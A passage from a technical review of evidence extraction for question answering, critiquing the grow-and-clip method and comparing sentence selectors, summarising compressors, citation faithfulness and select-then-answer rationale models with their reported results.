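Nine graduate students, all unpaid volunteers, rated the evidence from 1 to 5 for support, conciseness and readability. They were split into three groups, and everyone in a group saw the same evidence. Chen and colleagues write that they sampled 3,000 questions for each model and dataset. With nine models and two datasets, that makes 54,000 pieces of evidence, or 18,000 per rater if the groups divided them equally. Many were presumably duplicates, because models that agree on an answer get the same evidence. The researchers discarded evidence on which the raters disagreed too much, but do not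 report how much they discarded.

The average ratings were between 0.76 and 0.92, apparently after division by 5, so a rating of 0.8 would correspond to a mark of 4. For readability, a 4 means that the text is understandable but has one or two grammar mistakes. For support, it means that the answer "can be partly inferred" from the evidence. The ratings are respectable, but many of the texts must have been visibly damaged.

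An ablation that leaves out one module at a time gives a better idea of what each module contributes. Chen and colleagues ran one with BERT on *SQuAD* 2.0, using the correct answers to distill the evidence. The last column gives BERT's exact match, in percent, when it reads the evidence instead of the passage.

| Module left out | Support | Conciseness | Readability | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
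| None | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 85.0 |
| Sentence selection | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 72.0 |
| Clue words | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 70.2 |
| Growing | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 75.2 |
| Clipping | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 80.5 |

The ratings largely match each module's purpose. Evidence was rated less supportive without clue words, less readable without growing, and less concise without clipping. In Chen and colleagues' own figures, leaving out the clue words lowers exact match by 14.8 points and leaving out sentence selection lowers it by 13.0, which contradicts their claim that sentence selection matters most for accuracy.

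BERT scored 79.0 exact match when given the whole passage. Three of the four incomplete versions therefore did worse than no distillation, even though the algorithm had the correct answer to work from.

### Why the accuracy gains are partly circular

Evidence that the complete algorithm produced for the correct answers raised the accuracy of every model. The average gain in exact match was 3.1 points on SQuAD 1.1 and 3.5 points on SQuAD 2.0. For TriviaQA, Chen and colleagues report relative gains of 18.2% with web pages and 19.3% with Wikipedia articles, which correspond to average gains of 11.2 and 11.6 percentage points. The weakest model, a BERT system with a keyword search called BM25, rose from 47.2 to 63.8 on the web pages, a gain of 16.6 points, or 35%. Some of the figures for full contexts come from other papers, so differences in training may explain part of the gains.

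Much of the improvement, however, comes from giving the algorithm the correct answer. It picks sentences from which a model extracts that answer, never clips the answer, and removes most of the wrong alternatives. A 120-word passage contains 120 × 121 / 2 = 7,260 possible spans. Removing 78.5% of its words leaves about 26 words and 351 spans, one of which is certain to be right. Chen and colleagues suggest that some applications, such as search engines, have the correct answers available, but a system that has them does not need a model to find them.

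The gain is only partly circular. A model still has to choose among the remaining spans, and BERT often chose badly when the evidence had no clue words. The evidence must therefore keep some of the connection between question and answer. It would have been useful to compare the evidence with random cuts of the same length that also contained the correct answer. Many questions in *SQuAD* 2.0 have no answer in the passage, and Chen and colleagues do not explain what evidence they gave the models for these. If it looked different from the rest, the models could have learned to recognise unanswerable questions from the difference.

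In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced 20%, 50%, 80% and then all of the correct answers with predicted ones, used these answers to distill evidence, and retrained the models on it. When all the answers were predicted, accuracy was lower than with full contexts, by about 2 to 3% for many models on SQuAD and by more on TriviaQA. If shorter contexts had caused the improvement in the first experiment, they should have helped here too. The main difference was that the algorithm no longer had the correct answers.

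The small loss in accuracy on *SQuAD* is nearly what one would expect from any method that preserves the given answer, though Chen and colleagues take it as a good sign. If a second model always returned the answer the evidence was made from, it would repeat the first model's right and wrong answers and have exactly the same accuracy.

### Cut text for models and for people

Recent work has confirmed that models can answer questions well from text that is missing many of its words. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut texts to a quarter of their length without regard to the questions asked afterwards. On 300 paragraphs from MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, they used the same importance scores to keep either single words or whole sentences. Accuracy was higher when they kept words, by 11.7 points with one model and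 4.6 with another. Part of the reason is that word-level cutting drops function words first. It kept 48.0% of the content words in the relevant sentences, compared with 26.1% for deleting sentences at random. On articles about clinical trials, however, selecting sentences worked better.

Yao and colleagues also found that accuracy can overstate how well the remaining text supports a model's answers. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia documents, the model gave the official verdict 25.2 points more often after sentence selection than after random deletion. When the researchers scored the same answers against what the remaining text supported, they found no detectable difference between the two methods. This is another reason to be careful with Chen and colleagues' accuracy gains, which don't show whether a model's answer followed from the evidence.

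A model's success with a text also doesn't mean that people can read it. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, had models compress texts into a mixture of symbols, abbreviations and fragments of several languages. In a small test with ten texts and three questions about each, people's accuracy fell, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed high. Perplexity did reflect the change, rising from 9.63 to 176.60 under Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues were therefore right to score readability separately and to have people rate it.

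Other researchers prefer to keep sentences intact. According to *SAGE* (2026), recent systems for shortening contexts extract whole sentences because dropping tokens breaks the syntax. In *SelfElicit*, Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) use a model's attention to highlight evidence for that same model. They report that highlighting whole sentences helps more than highlighting single tokens.

### Whether the evidence explains the prediction

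The algorithm's design does not support Chen and colleagues' claim that the evidence explains the prediction, because the algorithm receives only the answer from the answering model. RoBERTa-large chooses the sentences, computes the scores and provides the attention weights, and WordNet and a parser handle most of the remaining steps. Most methods for highlighting words, by contrast, take measurements from the model they are meant to explain. For example, they may delete a word and record how the model's output changes, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes.

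Chen and colleagues list it as an advantage that every step of their algorithm is traceable. One can indeed trace how the algorithm chose the words, which helps with debugging, but this does not show how the model chose the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that several tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption does not justify giving the same evidence for the same answer, because it concerns models that make the same decisions on every input, and Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it even for those models. Agreement on a single question is much weaker evidence of shared reasoning, since two models may both answer "Denver Broncos", one because it read the passage and the other from parametric knowledge, and then disagree on the next question.

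The method is easier to defend for models that can only mark a span. Their answer has a definite position in the passage, and evidence that includes this position contains the words the model marked. However, the algorithm receives only the words of the answer, so if "Berlin" occurs in three sentences, the evidence may come from a different sentence than the answer did. Passing on the position as well would be easy, but it would not explain why the model marked that "Berlin". Models that write their answers have no marked position to pass on. Their answer may not occur in the context at all, and then the tree has no answer words to start from.

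Chen and colleagues could also have used the answering model to compute the scores. The support score would then have tested whether the same model gives the same answer from the evidence alone, which would give some indication of whether it relied on that evidence. Their accuracy experiments look similar, but they retrain the models on the evidence, so they do not test this. Chen and colleagues also never remove the evidence from the passage to see whether the answer changes.

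Taking the attention weights from the answering model would be another improvement, though a modest one. Liu and colleagues measured how well attention separates evidence from other sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, using the chance that a random evidence sentence scores higher than a random other sentence. Guessing would give 50%. The second half of the model's layers reached 91.6%, but the first quarter reached only 59.0%. RoBERTa is a different kind of model and these results are for sentences rather than words, but a first layer seems unlikely to pick out evidence well. The deeper layers also gave the evidence more attention even when the model answered wrongly, so a model can evidently attend to the right sentence and still fail to use it correctly.

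The use Chen and colleagues give for their evidence does not depend on faithfulness, because the reader in the Einstein example only checks whether the evidence supports the answer. People do catch mistakes this way. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes 11 cases in which participants answered correctly although ChatGPT had been wrong, and in 7 of them they had checked sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases in which participants checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

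For this check to work, evidence for wrong answers has to look worse than evidence for right ones. TriviaQA allows a better comparison than *SQuAD*, because the models made more mistakes on it. On the web pages, the BERT system with keyword search matched the correct answer only 47.2% of the time. The raters gave its evidence 0.82 for support, compared with 0.85 for evidence distilled from the correct answers. If the evidence for its right answers also averaged 0.85, the evidence for the rest averaged

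(0.82 − 0.472 × 0.85) / 0.528 = 0.79

This is a rough estimate, because some of the inexact answers were probably just worded differently. Still, 0.79 is close to the score for evidence from which the answer can be partly inferred, so the example of Einstein and Berlin may be unusually easy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the correctness of an answer does not affect the quality of its evidence. They consider this a strength, but it is a serious weakness for a reader who has to decide whether to believe the answer.

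## Selecting whole sentences or rewriting them

Cutting a passage word by word can garble it, as the grow-and-clip algorithm did with the sentence about Solomon. A system can avoid this by selecting whole sentences or by having a model write a short new text. Researchers first developed both approaches to explain answers and to speed up reading. Today developers mostly use them in retrieval-augmented generation, to shorten the retrieved documents before a language model reads them. There, the system produces the evidence before the answer, whereas grow-and-clip starts from a finished answer.

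### Sentences that people marked

The most direct way to train a sentence selector is to show it sentences that people chose. HotpotQA, published by Yang, Qi and colleagues in 2018, made this possible on a large scale, with about 113,000 questions. Its questions are multi-hop, meaning that the answer depends on facts from more than one text, usually two Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers marked the "supporting facts", the sentences that a reader needs for each answer. The selector can then be trained as a classifier that takes a question and a sentence and estimates the probability that a person marked that sentence.

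Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, selected sentences mainly for speed. They found that one sentence is enough to answer most questions in *SQuAD*, so they trained a selector to pass only a few sentences to the question-answering model. Answering became up to 13 times faster, and accuracy stayed about the same.

Human marks are good training data for support but, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, no guide to what a given model relied on.

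### Sentences that convince a judge

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) selects evidence without using marked sentences. It uses multiple-choice reading tests, with a trained question-answering model as the judge. A second model, the agent, receives one answer option and selects sentences from the passage. The agent does well if the judge, reading only those sentences, gives that option a high probability. The selected sentences also convinced other models and people. With evidence from the agents, people could answer questions correctly after reading only about 20% of the passage.

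The agents also selected evidence for wrong options, and it made those options more plausible even though every sentence was quoted accurately. An agent selecting evidence for Berlin as Einstein's birthplace would leave out the sentence about Ulm, just as grow-and-clip's search can. The evidence for an answer therefore shows how good a case the passage allows for it, which can be quite good even when the answer is wrong. Running an agent for every option and displaying the results side by side would be fairer. That is easy for a multiple-choice test, but for an open question somebody has to think of the alternatives first.

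### When an answer needs two facts

Selectors that score sentences one at a time have trouble with multi-hop questions. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example "When was Parasite's director born?" One document states that Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*, another that Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969, and a distractor that *Parasite* won an award in 2019. A selector that compares each sentence with the question and can keep only two will probably choose the sentences about the director and the award, because both name the film. It will miss the sentence about the birth, which doesn't mention the film and is clearly important only if you already know who directed it.

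Testing each sentence on a question-answering model causes a different problem. Given only the sentence about Bong's birth, a model may well answer "1969" because that is the only year in it. The selector could then stop, leaving evidence that yields the right answer but never mentions *Parasite*.

Sentences or documents can each be relevant to a question without together being sufficient to answer it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from legal scholarship and applies it to assistants that search records of past conversations. In one case, a user asked how many days a remote shutter release for a camera had taken to arrive. The search found the order on 5 February and several other records about photography, but missed the arrival on 10 February.

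Their results on 500 such questions show that counting how often a system finds a relevant record can be misleading. For 82.2% of the questions, a system called A-Mem retrieved at least one record that annotators had marked as containing answer information, but a language model that knew the correct answers judged only 38.0% of its sets of records sufficient. Mem0, another system, retrieved a marked record for only 64.8% of the questions, yet 48.0% of its sets were judged sufficient.

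Chen, Hua and Xiao built a scorer, RINSE, that judges the set before any model answers. It adds up three signals:

- whether each short stretch of the question has a match somewhere in the documents;
- whether a span-marking model prefers some answer in the documents to "no answer";
- whether the internal state of a small language model, after reading the documents together, resembles its state after reading sufficient sets.

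RINSE was tested on pairs of document sets, one sufficient and one insufficient, made for example by replacing a necessary document with a distractor. The measure was how often the sufficient set got the higher score, so guessing would give 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, compared with 0.721 for UPR, which ranks passages by relevance, and 0.784 for the commercial model GPT-6 Luna when asked directly.

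The HotpotQA pairs were easier than they look because the distractors shared fewer words with the question. RINSE scored 0.853 on them, but Chen, Hua and Xiao found that a crude count of the question's important words in each passage scored 0.941. When they kept only pairs tied on that count, RINSE scored 0.776, so it detects more than shared vocabulary, though less reliably than the 0.853 suggests.

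A selector can also choose sentences in sequence, so that each choice depends on the earlier ones. *Answering while Summarizing*, by Nishida, Nishida and colleagues, does this for HotpotQA. In the *Parasite* example, a selector that has taken the sentence about the director can then search for sentences about Bong Joon-ho.

### Writing a summary instead

Even the right sentences contain words that are unnecessary for the answer, as the opening example of *Grow-and-Clip* showed. Rewriting can remove these words and keep the text grammatical. It can also combine facts from two documents in one sentence, such as "Bong Joon-ho, the director of *Parasite*, was born in 1969".

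*Summarize-then-Answer* (2021) presents a system of this kind for multi-hop questions. One model reads the question and the paragraphs and writes a short summary, from which a second model answers. The summariser first learned from about 2,000 explanations written by people, then improved by trial and error, with rewards for summaries that were short and useful to the answering model. Its summaries were shorter than selected sentences and still sufficient for answering.

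One of the rewards was for containing the answer string, which encourages answer leakage. *Summarize-then-Answer* also reports an error in which the summary contained an invented fact. A selector cannot make this kind of error because it only copies sentences from the source, though it can still choose a misleading one.

### Selecting and rewriting in RECOMP

In *RECOMP*, Xu, Shi and Choi (2023) trained one compressor to select sentences from retrieved documents and another to rewrite the documents, so their results allow a comparison. To train the selector, they placed one candidate sentence at a time before the question and checked whether a language model, Flan-UL2, answered correctly. A sentence that led to the correct answer became a positive example, and up to five others that resembled the question but didn't help became negative examples. The selector converts the question and each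 sentence into separate vectors and uses their dot product as the sentence's score. It keeps the highest-scoring sentence, or the top two for HotpotQA, without considering how two sentences work together.

To train the summariser, Xu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write question-focused summaries of five retrieved documents. They removed the summaries that did not improve Flan-UL2's answers and trained a much smaller model to imitate the rest. The smaller model also learned to write nothing when the documents would not help.

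The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. The five documents had about 660 to 680 tokens in total. The selected sentences had 37 to 75 tokens, and the summaries had 32 to 64.

| What Flan-UL2 read | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 22.0 | 49.3 | 17.8 |
| All five documents | 39.4 | 62.4 | 32.8 |
| Selected sentences | 36.6 | 59.0 | 30.4 |
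| Summary | 37.0 | 58.7 | 28.2 |
| Best sentences, chosen with the correct answer known | 60.2 | 79.3 | 41.8 |

Both compressors removed about nine tenths of the text or more and lost between 2 and 5 points. In the last row, the model did better with the single best sentence than with five documents, but a sentence can help a model without supporting its answer. On Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, only 34% of these best sentences contained the correct answer. The model was right 60.2% of the time, so for at least 26% of all questions it gave the correct answer after reading a sentence that did not contain it. Some of these sentences may have helped the model recall the answer from its parametric knowledge, and others may have worked only by chance, since trying every sentence gives the model many chances to be right.

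The selector was trained on the same kind of signal, and here too the answering model was correct more often (36.6%) than the selected sentences contained the correct answer (28%). What the selector learned was also partly specific to Flan-UL2. With LLaMA-13B as the answering model, it had no clear advantage over an untrained selector on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The evidence that Perez and colleagues' agents selected transferred better to other models.

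Xu and colleagues also compared 30 summaries for each dataset with the documents. The documents fully supported 80% of the summaries on Natural Questions and 83% on TriviaQA, but only 67% on HotpotQA, where they did not support the other 33% at all. GPT-3.5's summaries did somewhat better, with 90%, 97% and 74% fully supported. The samples are small and the researchers judged them themselves, but the results suggest that rewriting goes wrong most often when it combines facts from several documents, which it should be good at.

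Summaries also tend to contain an answer, right or wrong. All the sampled summaries for Natural Questions had enough information to answer the question, yet only 34% of the summaries in the full test contained the correct answer. Differences in wording and empty summaries may explain part of this gap. When GPT-3.5's summary lacked the correct answer, Flan-UL2 still copied its answer from the summary 85% of the time. With the trained summariser's summaries, this figure improved to 39%. But when Flan-UL2 does copy from a summary, the summariser has in effect answered the question.

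### Current compressors

The review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes deciding what evidence reaches the model, and in what form, as now a standard stage of retrieval-augmented generation. Some methods compress documents into vectors, which readers cannot inspect. Several recent methods keep the text readable and use the surrounding text to decide which sentences to select.

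*Provence* (2025) describes a compressor that labels each token of a passage as worth keeping or not, then rounds these labels to whole sentences. On biomedical questions, it removed 67.4% of the text, and the share of answers that a language model judged correct fell only from 80.7% to 80.3%. RECOMP's selector reached 76.3% after removing a similar amount. The difference between Provence and RECOMP was larger on questions about course syllabuses, where full documents gave 52.9%. Provence got 51.0% after removing 76.5% of the text, and RECOMP's selector got 39.1% after removing 71.1%.

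EXIT uses a language model with two billion parameters to score each sentence in the context of the whole document, and keeps those that pass a fixed threshold. *EnComp* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as accurate but computationally demanding, and proposes a smaller model that needs to process each passage only once.

EnComp reads the question together with a retrieved passage and gives the passage a score, z, for how well it answers the question. It also scores each sentence by estimating how far z would fall without it:

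Δᵢ = z(q, P) − z(q, P without sᵢ)

where q is the question, P is the passage and sᵢ is the sentence. Suppose one passage contains all three sentences about *Parasite* and gets z = 2.0. If z would drop to −1.0 without the sentence about Bong's birth, that sentence scores 3.0. If it would drop to −0.5 without the sentence about the director, that one scores 2.5. Removing the award might only lower z to 1.9, for a score of 0.1. Both necessary facts now rank far above the distractor, even though neither is enough alone.

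During training, EnComp actually deletes each sentence and calculates z again, and it learns to predict the result from the intact passage. It also learns from HotpotQA's supporting facts. If a marked sentence i does not outscore an unmarked sentence j by at least a margin μ, training adds the penalty

max(0, μ − Δᵢ + Δⱼ)

where the two scores are the model's predictions. With μ = 1 and predicted scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.5. When the system is in use, it drops every passage with a low z, then keeps the sentences with the highest scores above a threshold, in their original order.

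Deleting one sentence at a time can miss evidence that appears more than once. If a passage gives Bong's birth year twice, removing either statement changes nothing, so both could score close to zero. The human marks should reduce this problem if annotators marked the repeated fact. EnComp also processes each retrieved passage separately. If the director and the birth year are in different passages, it evaluates the birth year without access to the fact that Bong directed *Parasite*.

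Do and colleagues compared the compressors on five datasets, three of them multi-hop, with 20 retrieved passages per question. The table shows percentages averaged over the datasets for two answering models of different sizes.

| Compressor | Text kept | Exact match, Llama 8B | Exact match, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 32.5 | 37.3 |
| EnComp | 16.0 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Provence | 15.5 | 30.9 | 34.7 |
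| EXIT | 35.1 | 30.0 | 34.1 |
| RECOMP, summary | 1.8 | 29.0 | 32.4 |
| RECOMP, selected sentences | 11.9 | 25.8 | 29.8 |

EnComp removed 84% of the text with almost no loss of accuracy. RECOMP's selector did worst. With the smaller model, it lost 38% of the correct answers on 2WikiMultihopQA and 25% on HotpotQA, both multi-hop datasets, but only 14 to 17% on the two single-hop datasets. One would expect this from a selector that scores each sentence alone, although the loss was just 13% on the third multi-hop dataset, where even full documents gave only 4.6% correct answers.

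The deletion scores seem to contribute little. When Do and colleagues trained the same model to predict only whether a sentence was marked, average accuracy fell by half a point or less. Most of EnComp's success probably comes from reading whole passages and from the supporting facts that people marked in 2018.

None of these compressors is designed for human readers. At about 100 words per passage, which is usual for this Wikipedia collection, 20 passages have about 2,000 words, and EnComp keeps about 320 of them. That leaves a language model much less text to process, but it is still a lot for a person to read as the reason for a one-word answer.

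### Citing a summary

A sentence selector can record where each sentence came from, but a summariser usually doesn't, so a citation to its summary leads the reader to text that no source contains. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mody (2026) measured how this affects citations.

The study used one answering model, Qwen2.5-7B, which had to cite a numbered text after each statement. The model answered 944 ambiguous factual questions from the dataset ASQA, using five Wikipedia passages for each, and 976 questions about research papers from QASPER. The compressors included a sentence selector, RECOMP's summariser and LLMLingua-2, which deletes single tokens. The study set them to keep between 50% and 5% of the text, but the settings had no effect on the summariser, which kept at most 8%.

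A separate language model then judged whether each cited text implied the statement. Mody scored every citation first against the text the answering model had read, and then against the original source. To trace a summary back to its source, the procedure took the ten source sentences that shared the most words with a piece of the summary and kept those that implied the whole piece. If none did, the citation got no credit.

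The table shows the share of citations that passed, with each compressor set to keep 25%.

| Compressor | ASQA, text read | ASQA, original source | QASPER, text read | QASPER, original source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sentence selector | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| RECOMP summary | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

After summarising, citations score 0.12 when checked against the sources. Checking them only against the summaries gives 0.86, which looks like an improvement on the 0.51 scored without summarising. Mody calls this attribution laundering. In one example, the model states that Virginia has 34 state parks and cites document 1, which supports this. But document 1 is the summary, and it has no link to the text it summarised.

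The figure of 0.12 probably greatly underestimates how often the sources support the statements. LLMLingua-2 scores even lower, although it only deletes words and all of its text therefore comes from the sources. The search also fails whenever a piece of a summary combines facts from two sentences, because it requires a single sentence to imply the whole piece. It found a source for only 41% of the summary pieces on ASQA, but Xu and colleagues read similar summaries themselves and found that the documents fully supported 80% of them.

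The scores do not fit together well either. If a source implies a summary and the summary implies a statement, the source must imply the statement. The sources supported 41% of the pieces and the summaries supported 86% of the citations, so at least 0.41 + 0.86 − 1 = 27% of the citations should have passed when checked against the sources. This is only a rough check because the averages cover slightly different items, but it suggests that the judging model made many mistakes. A different judging model gave nearly the same result on 100 of the questions (0.78 against the summaries and 0.13 against the sources), but nobody has compared either model's judgements with human ones. Mody acknowledges most of these limits and does not claim that the unsupported statements are false.

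Even if the true figure is several times higher, a reader who follows a citation to a summary cannot get from there to the source. A summariser could fix this by recording which sentences it used for each statement. Selecting whole sentences avoids the problem, but the model gives fewer of the expected answers as more text is cut. On ASQA, the share it gave fell from 0.34 with full documents to 0.32, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.15 as the selector kept 51%, 26%, 11% and 6% of the text. Citation scores were affected much less, so they do not reflect this loss.

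### What the answering model cannot have read

If the answering model received only the compressed text, it cannot have used anything else in the documents. *Summarize-then-Answer* presents this as an advantage of its design. Grow-and-clip offers no such guarantee, because the model may have read the whole passage. With a sentence selector, one can also list the sentences that the model never saw.

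This limits the possible sources of an answer, but the model can still ignore the evidence and use its parametric knowledge. Flan-UL2 answered 49.3% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without any documents. Telling a model to rely on the documents does not reliably prevent this. Chen, Hua and Xiao instructed 12 models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, and the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions.

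The limit also applies only to the answering model. The compressor has read everything, and a sentence it dropped may have influenced which others it kept. A summariser may add facts from its own parametric knowledge, so the answering model can rely faithfully on the summary even when the documents played no part in the answer. The limit is firmer for sentence selectors, which only copy text, but they often keep more than the answer depends on. If 320 words remain, the answer may depend on ten of them, and the compressor's scores cannot identify those ten because they measure what mattered for the compressor's selection, not for the answer.

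## Models that answer only from the evidence they select

The sentence selectors in retrieval systems limit what the answering model can read, but they usually keep more text than the answer depends on. Select-then-answer models aim to keep only what the answer needs. A selector reads the whole context and picks a short piece of evidence, and a separate answering model receives only this evidence and the question, if there is one. The answering model cannot have used any other part of the context, so *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) calls such evidence "faithful by construction".

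### Penalties for length and for scattered words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and an answering model together. Their main task was to predict the star ratings in beer reviews from the text. If a review gave a beer five stars for its look, the selector might pick "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the evidence.

For each word t, let zₜ be 1 if the selector picks the word and 0 if it does not. For a single rating, the cost of a selection is

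cost = (ŷ − y)² + λ₁ × Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ × Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where y is the reviewer's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and ŷ is the rating that the answering model predicts from the selected words alone. The first sum counts the selected words. The second counts the switches between selected and unselected text, so it penalises scattered words.

Lei and colleagues tried several weights, including λ₁ = 0.0003 for each selected word and λ₂ = 0.0006 for each switch between selected and unselected words. With these weights, the penalty for selecting ten consecutive words from the middle of a review is 10 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0042. Selecting ten isolated words involves 20 switches, so the penalty is 10 × 0.0003 + 20 × 0.0006 = 0.015. The difference is 0.0108, about the same as the penalty for a prediction that is half a star out (0.1² = 0.01).

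The selector was trained without labels showing which words were good evidence, but it mostly selected text on the right subject. When it selected 7% of the text to predict the rating for smell, 95.1% of the selected words came from sentences that people had labelled as being about smell. Selecting words by their attention weights gave 88.4%. This tests plausibility because it compares the selection with human labels.

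Lei and colleagues' model was hard to train. Each word is either selected or left out, so training cannot adjust a selection by small amounts. Lei and colleagues sampled selections and made those with lower loss more probable, which is a noisy process. When Jain and colleagues trained the model from five random starting points on a film review task, its F1 scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 out of 1.

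### Separate training and a fixed budget

Jain and colleagues proposed a simpler method, FRESH, which trains the parts separately:

1. Train a model on full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score each word's importance.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken stretch of a set length.
3. Train a new model that only ever receives these extracts.

The importance scores need not be faithful to the first model, because the new model gives the final answer. On MultiRC, where the task was to judge whether a proposed answer to a question was true, FRESH scored 0.67 with 20% of each passage, compared with 0.68 for a model that read the whole passage. Lei and colleagues' method scored 0.64.

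These extracts helped people much less. People judged 69% of the answers correctly when they read FRESH's unbroken extracts, 65% when they read random stretches of the same length, and 87% when they read evidence that other people had chosen.

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, went back to joint training but selected whole sentences and set a budget, π, for the share of sentences to keep. They derived their loss from the information bottleneck:

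loss = −log p(y | selected sentences) + β × Σⱼ KL(pⱼ, π)

Here y is the correct answer, pⱼ is the probability that the selector picks sentence j, and

KL(pⱼ, π) = pⱼ ln(pⱼ/π) + (1 − pⱼ) ln((1 − pⱼ)/(1 − π))

The penalty is zero if pⱼ equals π. With π = 0.2, it is 1.15 for a sentence that the selector picks with probability 0.9, but only 0.15 for a sentence picked with probability 0.02. Selecting a sentence with confidence therefore adds a large penalty, which is worthwhile only if the sentence improves the answer. In use, the system ranks the sentences and keeps the top share π, such as 4 out of 20, regardless of how many the question needs.

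On FEVER, this model scored 84.7 out of 100, compared with 89.5 for one that read the full context. On MultiRC the scores were 62.1 and 66.8. The gap nearly closed when people had marked the evidence in a quarter of the training examples, although *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) later found that the benefit of such marks varied with the task and the model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model almost matched the full-context model (65.2 to 65.6), but the full-context model was evidently missing a lot, since a model that read only human-chosen evidence scored 85.9.

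All these systems chose from a few labels or predicted a number. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but their basic design is still in use.

### Why the smallest sufficient evidence is hard to find

Instead of setting a budget, one could look for the smallest part of the context that preserves the model's answer, but the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of sentences or words. 20 sentences have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and 300 words have 2³⁰⁰.

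Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, call a part of the input a sufficient reason if the network's answer stays the same when something else replaces the rest. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Baseline:** a fixed filler replaces the rest, such as the mask token that BERT uses for hidden words.
- **Probabilistic:** random values replace the rest, and the answer must stay the same with probability at least 1 − δ, for a chosen δ.
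- **Robust:** the answer must stay the same for every possible replacement within a given range.

They treat finding a smallest sufficient reason as the yes-or-no problem of whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists. They prove that, for neural networks with ReLU activations (units that output the larger of their input and zero), this problem is NP-complete in the baseline case, Σ₂ᴾ-complete in the robust case and NPᴾᴾ-hard in the probabilistic case. NP-completeness means that one can quickly check a proposed subset, but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Complexity theorists widely believe that the robust and probabilistic problems are even harder.

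Approximation doesn't help much in the worst case. For baseline and probabilistic reasons, it is NP-hard even to find one within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size, where n is the number of features and ε is any positive number. When ε is small, that guarantee is barely better than returning the whole input, which is within a factor of n as long as the smallest reason isn't empty.

Selecting short evidence may be much easier in ordinary texts than in the worst case. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, for example, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) start with a trained classifier and gradually adjust a mask over the words until the visible ones indicate the answer and the hidden ones do not. This method is not guaranteed to find the smallest set of words, but it needs no specially trained selector.

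### Training a network to give its own sufficient reason

Bassan and colleagues avoid a separate search for each answer by training the network to output the reason as well. One output, h₁, gives the answer, and another, h₂, gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Words that score at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, the network processes the text a second time with the other words replaced. The loss is

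L = L_pred + λ × L_faith + ξ × L_card

L_pred penalises wrong answers on the full text. L_faith penalises the network if the second pass does not reproduce the first answer, whether or not that first answer was correct. L_card is the sum of the word scores, and minimising it keeps the reason short.

They tested this on text with BERT, using IMDB film reviews and SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related. The table compares the trained network with two methods that search for words sufficient for an ordinary classifier's answer. It gives the average percentage of the text included in the reason and the percentage of answers that stayed the same when mask tokens replaced the rest.

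| Method | IMDB, text kept | IMDB, answer survived | SNLI, text kept | SNLI, answer survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 29.0 | 98.1 | 39.0 | 95.9 |
| SIS | 22.6 | 97.9 | 12.7 | 49.3 |
| Anchors | 1.1 | 39.6 | 10.0 | 40.2 |

The trained network took about a thousandth of a second per text, while the searches took 15 to 95 seconds, and its accuracy fell by less than one point. On IMDB, SIS did almost as well with less text, so the network's main gain there was speed. The network's reasons were also fairly long. When Bassan and colleagues trained it using random words instead of mask tokens as replacements, it kept about half of the text.

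The answer this network shows comes from its first pass, which reads the full text, so it is not a select-then-answer model. If the second pass gives the same answer, the selected words were enough to produce it, but the network may still have used other words in the first pass.

### Selecting first when the answer is several sentences long

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, applied the same idea to language models that write longer answers and summaries. The model first copies out relevant passages from the documents. It then sorts them into groups, one for each sentence of the answer. Finally, it writes sentence i + 1 from the next group, Cᵢ₊₁, and the sentences it has already written, aiming for a high value of

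p(sᵢ₊₁ | s₁, …, sᵢ, Cᵢ₊₁)

Each group then serves as the citation for its sentence.

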